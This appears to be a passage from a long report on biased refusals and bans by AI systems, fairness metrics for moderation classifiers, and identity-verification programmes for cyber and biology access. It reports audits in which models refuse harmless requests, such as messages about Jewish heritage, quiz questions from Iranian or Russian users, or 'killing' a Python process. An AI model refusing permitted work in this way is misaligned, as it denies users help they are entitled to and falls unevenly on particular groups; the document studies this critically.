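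Al Hasan and Biswas also report, on weaker evidence, that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. In the most striking result, Airavata complied with 9% of harmful prompts about people with mental disabilities. But DeepSeek-R1-7B complied most often with harmful prompts about Jewish people, and then only 0.6% of the time. The two judges also disagreed about what counts as harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other, a larger difference than any the study reports between groups for that model. The judges agreed closely about refusals, so the findings on harmless prompts are more reliable.

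Ideally, a model would refuse every malicious request, whichever group it targets. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for malicious requests, such as a request for an essay arguing that members of some group should not hold important jobs. They filled in each template with 41 different groups and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

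The models were most likely to refuse when the target was a group that has suffered a lot of discrimination. Among religions, they refused most often when the targets were Jews or Muslims and least often when they were Taoists. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, and Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least protected. Transgender people got more protection than men or women, except from GPT-4o, which treated the genders about equally.

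Whether this is unfair depends partly on how much harm abuse does to each group. Abuse of Mexicans in the United States may do more damage than abuse of Canadians, so a company could defend extra caution about abuse of Mexicans. But that defense works only if the caution matches the harm, and it is hard to believe that anyone weighed the harms and decided that Taoists needed the least protection. The difference more probably arose because the models' training data contained many examples of antisemitic abuse and hardly any of abuse of Taoists.

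Models that handle pictures show similar differences. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) showed six models pictures of people from five ethnic groups and asked questions about them. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of questions about Asian people and 49% about Middle Eastern people, and Qwen2-VL refused 51% about Asian people and 35% about black people. The test used only ten computer-generated pictures for each group, but the gaps persisted with real photographs.

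Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,002 computer-generated faces look gay or straight and also Asian, black, Hispanic or white. Google's model almost never refused, while OpenAI's still refused about 24% of the requests after five tries. OpenAI's model refused "gay" requests more often than "straight" ones, and requests for Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those for black and white ones. It sometimes refused a request and then accepted it on another try.

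A company has good reason to refuse a request to make a face "look gay", since the result is likely to be a stereotype. But a request to make a face "look straight" also assumes that sexual orientation shows in a face. If the word "gay" alone makes a refusal more likely, the model is partly responding to the mention of gay people.

Such differences also affect users, because people tend to ask about their own lives. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless messages that mention Judaism and 1% of all other harmless messages. A Jewish user who mentions Judaism in 50 of 1,000 harmless messages can expect 14.5 refusals, while a non-Jewish user who mentions it in 5 of 1,000 can expect about 10.5, even though the model has no information about either user. A company will miss this difference if it tests only whether its model treats Jewish and non-Jewish users alike when they send identical messages.

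### What these audits can miss

Most of the audits count refusals of single messages, and the results can depend on the counting method. The easiest method is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Li and colleagues compared this with having GPT-4o read each reply and judge whether it did what the user asked. GPT-3.5 used the stock phrases less often when users had introduced themselves, but it did not refuse less often overall, because it refused more gently by changing the subject. Users aged 13 to 17 got the fewest stock refusals for the same reason, so a keyword search alone would have made the model look most lenient with them.

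Haq and Saldías also used keywords, but they checked 504 replies by hand and found that their list had flagged no satisfactory answers and missed very few failures. However, the list counted requests for clarification together with refusals, which are different experiences for the user.

The invented users are a bigger limitation. Few people state their race and job before asking about anarchism, and biographies written by a chatbot are likely to exaggerate. In the ones Li and colleagues used, Asian-American and Hispanic users always named the country their families came from, while black and white users did not always, and women mentioned their gender while men did not. A difference in refusals might therefore be a response to an immigrant background or an unusually personal introduction rather than to race or gender. Memory features make such biographies less artificial than they seem,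 though. If a chatbot stores the fact that a user is from Iran, it may accompany every later question, even when the user would never have mentioned it.

Most of the audits also test a model on its own. People who use Claude or ChatGPT also encounter safety classifiers, account reviews and identity checks, any of which could treat groups differently. Datta and colleagues tested commercial services through the interfaces that developers use, which is closer to real conditions, but none of these studies measured whether companies wrongly ban some groups more often than others. Outsiders would find this difficult to measure because they would have to open many matched accounts and use them for months, and the accounts might be banned for being so similar. Companies could measure it far more easily because they already have records of flags, appeals and reversed bans.

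### How a classifier learns to suspect a group

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise abuse from 100,000 comments, 10,000 of them abusive. The word "Muslim" appears in 300 of the abusive comments and 450 of the harmless ones, so 40% of the comments with the word are abusive, compared with 10% of all comments. The word is six times as likely to appear in an abusive comment as in a harmless one (a likelihood ratio of 6). Nobody programmed the classifier to treat the word as a warning sign, but doing so is correct for these comments.

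The company then uses the classifier in a chatbot, where most people who type "Muslim" are asking about prayer times or what to wear to a wedding. The word is now almost useless for predicting abuse, but the classifier still treats it as raising the odds sixfold. This is a version of the reference-class problem, because the company is applying a rate from hostile online comments to people asking ordinary questions.

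Lucas Dixon and colleagues described this problem in 2018 in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* and proposed adding harmless examples that contain the overrepresented words. In the example above, adding 2,250 harmless comments with the word "Muslim" would lower the share of abuse among comments with that word to 10%, about the same as among the rest. The word alone would then no longer predict abuse, so the classifier would have to learn from what the comments say about Muslims.

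That remedy assumes that the labels are correct, but the people who label training examples make mistakes, and the classifier learns those too. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that labellers were more likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, and that classifiers trained on such labels reproduced the bias. A company could easily overlook this, because if the same labellers also label the test data, the classifier will get an excellent score when its outputs match their labels.

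Removing every mention of race from the data does not solve the problem either, because dialect can act as a proxy. Haq and Saldías review research in which some language models described African Americans favorably when a prompt named their race but judged speakers harshly when only dialect suggested it. They also describe how automated filters meant to remove toxic or poor-quality text remove a lot of harmless African American English. This dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, so models are trained on few ordinary examples of it. Reward models, which score replies during training, also tend to give standard English higher scores.

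In Haq and Saldías's own experiment, Gemma failed on African American English only slightly more often than on standard English. Dialect may mislead a classifier that checks a single post for hate speech more easily than a chatbot asked to finish a sentence, so errors by such classifiers don't show that chatbots now refuse people who write in dialect.

Efforts to protect a group can cause errors too. If developers train a model to refuse thousands of attacks on Jewish people but show it few ordinary conversations about Judaism, it may learn to refuse whenever Judaism comes up. Al Hasan and Biswas suspect that uneven examples also explain why some models protect disabled people poorly, though they could not check the training data.

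Errors can then grow through feedback. Suppose a platform has two groups of 10,000 users, and 1% of each group breaks the rules. A slightly biased classifier sends 2,000 accounts from the first group to human reviewers and 500 from the second. If the reviewers find violations in 1% of the accounts they check from each group, they confirm 20 in the first group and five in the second. If the company then trains a new classifier on these results and labels every other account innocent, including those nobody reviewed, the training data will contain four times as many labeled violators from the first group, even though both groups break the rules at the same rate.

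This resembles the ratchet effect that Harcourt described in policing. The audits above did not test whether it happens at AI companies. The company can avoid it by training only on accounts that somebody reviewed. It could also review a small random sample of unflagged accounts to find violations that the classifier tends to miss.

### Collective guilt or plain error?

Collective-guilt reasoning, which holds people suspect because others in their group did wrong, fits only some of these cases. When a user asked Llama-2 how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in the Python language, the model said it could not help with harming any living being, including a Python process. The refusal came from misreading a word, not from distrust of programmers as a group.

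The refusal of the message about Jewish heritage is also an error, but a crueller one. Abuse directed at Jewish people probably made the word look dangerous, and the model then refused to talk to a Jewish person about being Jewish. The user is treated worse because of what other people did to the group, whereas collective guilt would mean distrusting the user for something that other Jewish people had done.

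Claude 3 Opus came closer to assigning collective guilt when it refused to answer questions about weapons and nuclear power for less educated users from Iran or Russia. If it refused because it associated those countries with nuclear programmes or wars, it was treating individuals as suspect because of their governments. But suspicion can't fully explain the refusals, because the questions came from general quizzes and Claude also refused to answer the same users' questions about anatomy and women's health.

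Collective-guilt reasoning can influence a classifier through prejudiced training labels. A labeller may have judged a tweet threatening because of beliefs about black people in general. The classifier learns to reproduce that judgment without holding those beliefs. The result is the same for the person whose message it blocks, but the remedy is to correct the labels rather than change anyone's mind.

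The effects of the feedback example are the closest to collective guilt. Reviewers examine a user's account because the system has already caught other members of the group, and it caught more of them only because it checked more of them. The company may sincerely believe it is following the evidence. But if it tells users it banned them for breaking the rules when all it has is a score built this way, it is accusing them because of what other people did and an error in how it counted those people.

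## What would it mean for refusals and bans to be fair?

An audit can show that a company bans one group more often than another, but whether that is unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Researchers have proposed several, mostly in debates about courts, lenders and employers. Suppose a company has 100,000 users in each of two groups, and 2% of group A and 1% of group B are malicious. The company bans every account its safety classifier flags.

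### Three ways to compare groups

Three common fairness standards each require two percentages to be equal. In the formulas, P(flag | A) is the share of group A that the classifier flags, and P(flag | innocent, A) is the share of A's innocent members that it flags.

- Equal flag rates: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B). The same share of each group loses its accounts.
- Equal false-positive rates: P(flag | innocent, A) = P(flag | innocent, B). An innocent user runs the same risk in either group.
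- Equal precision: P(malicious | flag, A) = P(malicious | flag, B). The same share of banned users is guilty in each group.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists these as statistical parity, false positive rate parity and predictive parity.

Equal flag rates are the easiest to check, because the company only has to know who belongs to each group and whom it banned. But this standard ignores whether the banned users broke any rules, so a company could comply by banning random members of group B until the rates matched. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) used it to compare how four commercial moderation classifiers treated comments about different groups. OpenAI's classifier had the largest gaps, and all four did worst on comments about sexual orientation. The comparison also included a program that labels comments safe or unsafe at random. It is useless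 as a moderator but does very well on this measure, because its labels don't depend on which group a comment mentions. Google's classifier did almost as well, but it also flagged a larger share of comments than the other three, so its result may not mean that it moderates well.

Flag rates can also differ for a good reason. If the comments about one group are more often abusive, a good classifier will flag more of them. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by also comparing comments with a similar attitude to the group. Al Hasan and Biswas similarly warn that raw refusal rates can mislead when some groups appear more often in harmful prompts than in harmless ones.

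Equal false-positive rates protect innocent users, and a company should check them separately from how well its filter catches harmful prompts. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, tested a filter trained on prompts that were almost all in standard American English. The filter caught harmful prompts equally well in every dialect, but its false-positive rates differed between dialects by an average of 11.5 percentage points. A company that checked only how many harmful prompts the filter caught would have missed this gap. Balanced training data removed it, though the paper considers such data practically impossible to collect for marginalised dialects.

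Equal precision matters to whoever acts on a flag. If half of the flagged users in group A are guilty but only a third of those in group B are, a reviewer who knows this has a reason to treat flags from the two groups differently.

### Why a company can't meet all three

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of the malicious users in each group, and half of the users it flags in each group are malicious. In A it catches 1,600 malicious users and flags 1,600 innocent ones, which is 1.6% of the 98,000 innocent members. In B it catches 800 malicious users and flags 800 innocent ones, which is 0.8% of 99,000. Precision is the same in both groups, but an innocent member of A is about twice as likely to lose their account.

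Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities involved are tied together:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the precision, FNR is the share of malicious users the classifier misses, and FPR is the false-positive rate. The malicious users it catches make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share of the group who are innocent but flagged, and dividing by 1 − *p* gives the share of innocent users who are flagged, which is the FPR. When precision is 50%, (1 − PPV) / PPV is 1, so the FPR is 0.02 / 0.98 × 0.8 in A and 0.01 / 0.99 × 0.8 in B. If two groups have different base rates but equal precision and equal catch rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

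Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were correct because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones.

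The gap can appear even if the classifier has no information about groups. In the example, 3,200 members of A and 1,600 members of B behave suspiciously, and half of these people in each group are malicious. A has twice as many innocent people who look suspicious, so twice as many innocent people in A get banned.

The table shows what happens under each standard if the classifier still catches 80% of malicious users in both groups and wrongly flags about 2,400 people in total.

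| Standard the company meets | Users flagged (A, B) | Innocent users flagged (A, B) | Guilty share of flagged users (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 3.2%, 1.6% | 1.6%, 0.8% | 50%, 50% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 2.8%, 2.0% | 1.2%, 1.2% | 58%, 40% |
| Equal flag rates | 2.4%, 2.4% | 0.8%, 1.6% | 67%, 33% |

Equal flag rates simply reverse the original unfairness, since innocent members of B are now twice as likely to lose their accounts.

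The company can equalize both precision and false-positive rates if it catches fewer malicious users. To lower A's false-positive rate to 0.8%, it could flag only about 790 innocent members of A. If half of the flagged users are malicious, it would then catch only about 790 of A's 2,000 malicious users, about 800 fewer than before.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. The first of its three conditions is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out to be malicious. The second is that innocent people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that malicious people have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same proportion of malicious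 people or the scores predict perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those exceptions nearly applies.

That leaves some room when misuse is rare, because base rates of 2% and 1% are only one percentage point apart, and the false-positive rates in the example differ by even less. But 800 more innocent people lose their accounts in A than in B, even if the company might call the difference in rates small.

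### Which standard should give way?

The choice of fairness measure can depend on what happens to the people flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false-positive rates for detention, where a mistake locks up someone who would not have offended. It suggests that equal miss rates may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look, and that calibration may matter more for a score that a doctor interprets. A ban is most like detention, sending a conversation to a second classifier is like the screening test, and a risk score for a human reviewer is like the score a doctor interprets.

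This is sensible, but a company can equalise false-positive rates by treating one group worse. In the same book's worked example, the rates are 26.7% for the first group and 9.3% for the second, and the remedy lowers the second group's threshold until its rate reaches 26.9%. The system then misses far fewer offenders in the second group, but it wrongly flags nearly three times as many innocent people there, and innocent people in the first group gain nothing.

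*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) objects to treating unequal error rates as a sign of discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts were excellent, and nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance, but the first city's mayor could still complain that its sunny days got a much gloomier forecast than equally sunny days in the second.

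The example shows that a gap in false-positive rates doesn't prove prejudice. The gap can still be harmful, because an innocent member of A is twice as likely to be banned as an innocent member of B on account of what other people do. Unlike days, users can supply more evidence. Suppose a review clears three-quarters of the innocent people flagged in each group and none of the guilty. The false-positive rates fall to 0.4% in A and 0.2% in B. Innocent members of A still face twice the risk, but the gap shrinks from 0.8 percentage points to 0.2 without making any innocent person worse off.

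Current moderation systems are inaccurate enough that they can become fairer by several standards before companies have to choose between those standards. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on posts that mentioned various groups. Given only a written policy, the model mislabeled 41% of the non-hateful posts as hate speech. The rate was 82% for posts about Jewish people and 14% for posts about women. Adding learned decision rules cut the overall rate to 17% and also made the model better at identifying hate speech.

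### Treating similar users alike

None of these standards promises anything to a particular person. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed one that does, now known as individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. It needs a measure of how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one. For a ban, the rule is

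|P(ban *x*) − P(ban *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *d*(*x*, *y*) is the difference between users *x* and *y*. If two users are 0.1 apart and the company bans one with a probability of 60%, it must ban the other with a probability between 50% and 70%. Within these limits, the company can choose whichever policy suits it best.

An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. If the company bans everyone with a risk score of 80 and nobody with 79, two nearly identical users have ban probabilities of 100% and 0%. The rule would require a lottery near the cut-off, which few users would accept. A company could instead warn borderline users or have a person review their cases rather than ban them, so that a tiny difference in score no longer decides whether somebody keeps their account.

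The hard part is deciding what makes two users similar. Suppose two penetration testers have the same kind of contract and send the same requests, one in standard English and the other in Singlish. The distance between them should be zero. A criminal could send the same requests and should be far from both, but the company can tell them apart only if it has evidence about the contracts. So a good measure would include whose systems a user wants to test, whether the owner agreed, and what the user did after earlier warnings. It would leave out dialect and ethnicity. Account age is a harder case, because it predicts misuse on some platforms but doesn't reflect anything a new user has chosen to do.

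Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to challenge, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They acknowledged that obtaining it was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. If an AI company published its measure, attackers would also learn which features of innocent users to imitate. The company could still publish what it ignores, such as dialect, without revealing much about how it detects attacks.

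Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that in many applications, a natural measure of similarity between two people is the difference between their true probabilities of the outcome. But the company doesn't know those probabilities. If it estimates them partly from nationality, two users with identical records will count as different because they hold different passports, and the measure doesn't determine whether that is fair.

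### Do group and individual fairness rest on different principles?

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals, which some people see as conflicting, can express the same two principles: decision-makers should treat like cases alike, and people should not lose out because of circumstances beyond their control. On this view, the real disagreement is over why groups differ.

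In Binns's example, a college concludes that hardship lowers the entrance test scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It could admit the same share of applicants from each group, which is a group standard. Or it could add 100 points to those applicants' scores and treat applicants with similar totals similarly, which is an individual standard. If the college instead thought the difference came from personal choices, it could still use either a group standard, by requiring equal calibration, or an individual standard, by comparing raw scores.

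If the classifier flags more innocent members of group A because its training data included little of their dialect, the company should correct for that, and can do so with either kind of standard. If it flags more of them because more people in group A try to break into servers, calibration is a better fit.

However, the comparison with college admissions fails when injustice has helped lead people to actually intend harm. Poverty may have pushed some members of A into crime, but ransomware does the same damage to a hospital whatever the attacker's background. A company that discounted good evidence of malice for this reason would leave the hospital to suffer the consequences of the injustice. Bias in the measurement is therefore a much stronger reason to adjust a risk score than injustice in the user's background.

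Binns separates both kinds of fairness from individual justice, the idea that each case deserves judgment on its own facts. No classifier can provide individual justice, because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, however many features it uses. A system that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' rule perfectly may still disappoint people who demand to be treated as individuals. A human reviewer comes closer to individual justice if they can consider facts missing from the database.

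### Accurate scores in many groups at once

Scores can be calibrated for a large group but wrong for smaller groups within it. Suppose all 2,000 malicious members of A are among the 10,000 members whose payment cards the company could not confirm. A score of 2% for every member of A is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but it is far too low for those 10,000, of whom 20% are malicious, and too high for the other 90,000, none of whom are malicious.

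Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' remedy is multicalibration. The company lists many groups, which may overlap, such as members of A, people with unconfirmed cards, and new users who write in Singlish. In every group, and at every level of score, the average score must be within a chosen tolerance of the true rate (the definition lets a small fraction of each group miss this target). The algorithm works as follows:

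1. Give each user a starting score, such as 50% or the output of an existing classifier.
2. For each group and each narrow band of scores, compare the average score of the members in that band with the share of them who proved malicious.
3. If the two figures differ by more than the tolerance, shift all of those members' scores by the difference.
4. Check every group again, since correcting one can upset another, and stop when nothing needs correcting.

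In the example, the algorithm first gives everyone in A a score of 2%. It then finds that people with unconfirmed cards are malicious 20% of the time and raises their scores. On the next pass, it finds no malicious users among the members of A who still have a score of 2%, so it lowers their scores to zero. The process always ends because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount.

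Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and large companies can use it. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and finds the badly scored groups automatically. Meta has used it on hundreds of models. In live tests on 27 of them, it beat the existing calibration method on 24. These tests measured predictive performance, so they are better evidence that the method is practical than that it makes bans fairer.

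It has two limits that matter for bans. First, scores can be accurate in every group while false-positive rates still differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this, giving the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease more common among Ashkenazi Jews, where it would be wrong to lower people's risk estimates just to equalise errors. Second, the tolerance is a fixed number of percentage points. If it is one point, a group in which one user in 100,000 is malicious can have a score of nearly 1%, almost a thousand times too high. In their main result, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of labelled cases needed by about 45.

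Many moderation models are not even calibrated in the ordinary sense. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same harmful and harmless items and found them all overconfident. Adjusting each model's confidence with a single number cut the calibration error to between a sixth and about a third of its original size. But half of the test items were harmful, so even a model perfectly calibrated on them would need correcting before use in a group where harm is rarer. If such a model assigns a 95% probability that a test item is harmful, the same evidence about a member of group B, where 1% are malicious, supports only about a 16% probability that the person is malicious.

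### Why bans are hard to audit

Every standard except equal flag rates and some versions of individual fairness requires the company to know who was malicious. Banks have a version of this problem, known as selective labels, because they learn whether the people they lent to repaid, but never whether the people they refused would have. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the answer exists but is hidden and cases where it never exists. Both happen with bans. A banned user may already have had a plan that the company never saw, or may have been curious and undecided.

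*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that an error rate based only on known outcomes may overstate a system's accuracy where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. An AI company knows even less about outcomes than a bank does. The bank can see which borrowers miss payments, but the company often doesn't learn what the users it accepts went on to do, because an attack on somebody else's server may never be traced to a chat.

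The company also has to know which group each user belongs to. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that most institutions that run audits lack complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. Companies have good privacy reasons not to ask about users' ethnicity or religion. A voluntary survey of current users would protect privacy better but leave out everyone who had already lost their account.

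Small samples make the results unreliable even when the data are good. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* had only four harmless posts about Arabs and nine about white people, so one changed decision moved the rate for Arabs by 25 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that ignoring this uncertainty leads auditors to mistake chance for bias and to miss real harm. If the company in the example checked 500 innocent users in each group, it would expect eight wrongly flagged in A and four in B. A gap that large would appear about 30% of the time even if both groups faced the same risk. With 5,000 in each group, it would expect about 80 and 40, a gap that chance would hardly ever produce.

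Refusals are easier to audit than bans because the company can send matched messages that it knows are harmless, as in the audits of models, without needing anyone's personal data. It could adapt this method to bans by taking the histories of accounts it has confirmed as innocent, rewriting them in another dialect, and running its account classifier on both versions. This would show whether the classifier reacts to the dialect itself, but it would miss the kind of gap in the example, where more of A's innocent members behave in ways that look suspicious.

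## How do know-your-customer schemes for AI models work?

An innocent user whose behavior looks suspicious can sometimes clear up the suspicion by proving who they are. Companies that allow this have borrowed a practice from banks called know-your-customer (KYC), in which a company checks who its customers are and how risky they are before serving them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the penetration tester who wants an exploit for the upload program would have to pass such a check first.

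### From banks to cloud computing

American law requires banks to check their customers to prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Egan and Heim (2023) describe these duties in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A bank must identify each customer, including the people who own or control a company that opens an account, and assess how risky the customer is. It must also investigate riskier customers more closely, keep monitoring accounts, and report suspicious activity to the government. Suppose a café opens an account. The bank checks the café's registration and the owner's passport and rates the business as low-risk. If the café later starts depositing $2 million in cash every month, the bank must reassess that rating, although nothing about the owner's identity has changed.

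Banks also apply rules to whole groups of customers. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, lists countries with weak safeguards and calls for extra checks on customers from them. In August 2023 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. Even an honest business from Myanmar therefore faces more questions than the café.

These checks are expensive, and some customers evade them. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion complying with rules against financial crime in 2022. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split larger sums into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress later made this a crime.

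Egan and Heim proposed similar checks for compute providers, mainly the cloud companies that rent out the chips used to train AI models. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. Egan and Heim preferred checks to a complete ban, partly because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

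Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold for the duty at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4. A provider can work out how much computation a customer has used from its bills, without looking at the customer's data. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days. A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify its owners, directors and senior managers and say what the computing power was for.

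The provider would also report "high-risk" customers to the government. Some suggested signs of risk concern the customer's own position or conduct, such as appearing on a sanctions list or asking for far more computing power than leading models need. Others concern its associations, such as a director's current affiliation with a research institution in a "country of concern". Such an affiliation may justify asking the company about it, but it is weak evidence of what the company intends to build.

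In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked one of them, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the middle of that year, so the proposal did not bind cloud companies.

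Neither proposal would affect the penetration tester, because asking a finished model for an exploit takes very little computing power. A company that wants to check the users of its models needs a trigger other than computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic both base their checks on the kind of help the customer wants.

### OpenAI: from an identity card to Daybreak

OpenAI began to verify organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation could unlock advanced models by supplying a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit makes it harder to return under another name after a ban, but it also restricts honest people with two accounts. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,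 one user reported verifying a personal account and then being unable to verify a business account older than ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the company's current checks, which can cover both the business and the person. A business may have to give its legal name, address and tax or registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. A person photographs a physical ID and may also have to take a selfie to be compared with the photo on the ID.

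None of this shows whether somebody works in security. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a separate pilot for that purpose. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for the highest tiers that is trained to refuse less often.

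The programme is now part of Daybreak, whose two tiers date from August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and checking reported flaws, while Daybreak Red covers vulnerability research, exploits and authorised security testing. An individual who wants Blue access goes through several steps:

1. The applicant must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak, and have a suitable paid plan.
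2. They turn on stricter account security and register a hardware key, a small physical device that they need when they log in.
3. They verify their identity through Persona, a company that checks documents for other businesses. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.
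4. OpenAI weighs the result together with the intended use, the risks, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.
5. If OpenAI approves the application, the user must still switch Daybreak on before making a request.

Unlike the passport check, the hardware key protects against stolen passwords. It stores a secret that never leaves the device, so a criminal who tricks a verified researcher into revealing a password still can't log in. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a key. Members who no longer have a qualifying key on their account can lose access and have to verify their identity again.

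Joining the lower tier, Blue, may change little for the penetration tester. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model still refuses this kind of request. A freelance tester who provides a passport and buys a hardware key could therefore get almost the same answer about an exploit as an ordinary user. Blue is more useful for ordinary defensive work, which the test did not measure.

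Individuals cannot apply for Red, and Blue alone does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. On the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can reduce refusals for a Blue user only if the user works within an organisation with Red approval. Someone who changes employers can therefore get a different answer, even with the same documents.

### Anthropic: three tiers

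Anthropic began by giving a small group of selected organisations its most capable model through Project Glasswing in April 2026. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Since October the programme has had the following tiers.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
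|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

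An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government ID, describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic requires much stronger evidence for Red Team Access. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services and two testers with certificates in offensive security. It also needs a recent client reference, test report or contract document with the confidential parts removed. All Red Team applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

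This is fairly good individual evidence, since it concerns work the applicants have done. A certificate shows skill, and a reference suggests that a client trusted the firm with its systems. But by default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting, and a firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

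The October version of the programme's page listed reasons why some organisations might not qualify. Anthropic considered what an organisation does, whether Anthropic could confirm this, and the legal environment, including the risk that somebody might force the organisation to share its access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. A security firm with an excellent record could therefore still be a poor candidate because of its country's laws or its clients. By early December the page no longer included this list.

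For Specialized Access, Anthropic works with the US government to review every organisation. This makes some sense, since a government may know about threats to power grids that a software company doesn't. But it also means that a grid operator in another country depends partly on a foreign government's judgment.

### Biology programmes

In biology, the companies rely even more on institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for selected institutions with service agreements. Organisations can now apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* for fewer restrictions on its general models. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The organisation also promises to have controls against misuse by its staff and to report suspected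 misuse within 24 hours.

OpenAI has a separate family of models for biologists, GPT-Rosalind. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work and a Research tier for frontier work. Companies and universities can apply under business agreements, and laboratories at US universities can also apply through an academic plan led by their principal investigator. A laboratory's approval does not extend to everyone with an email address from its university.

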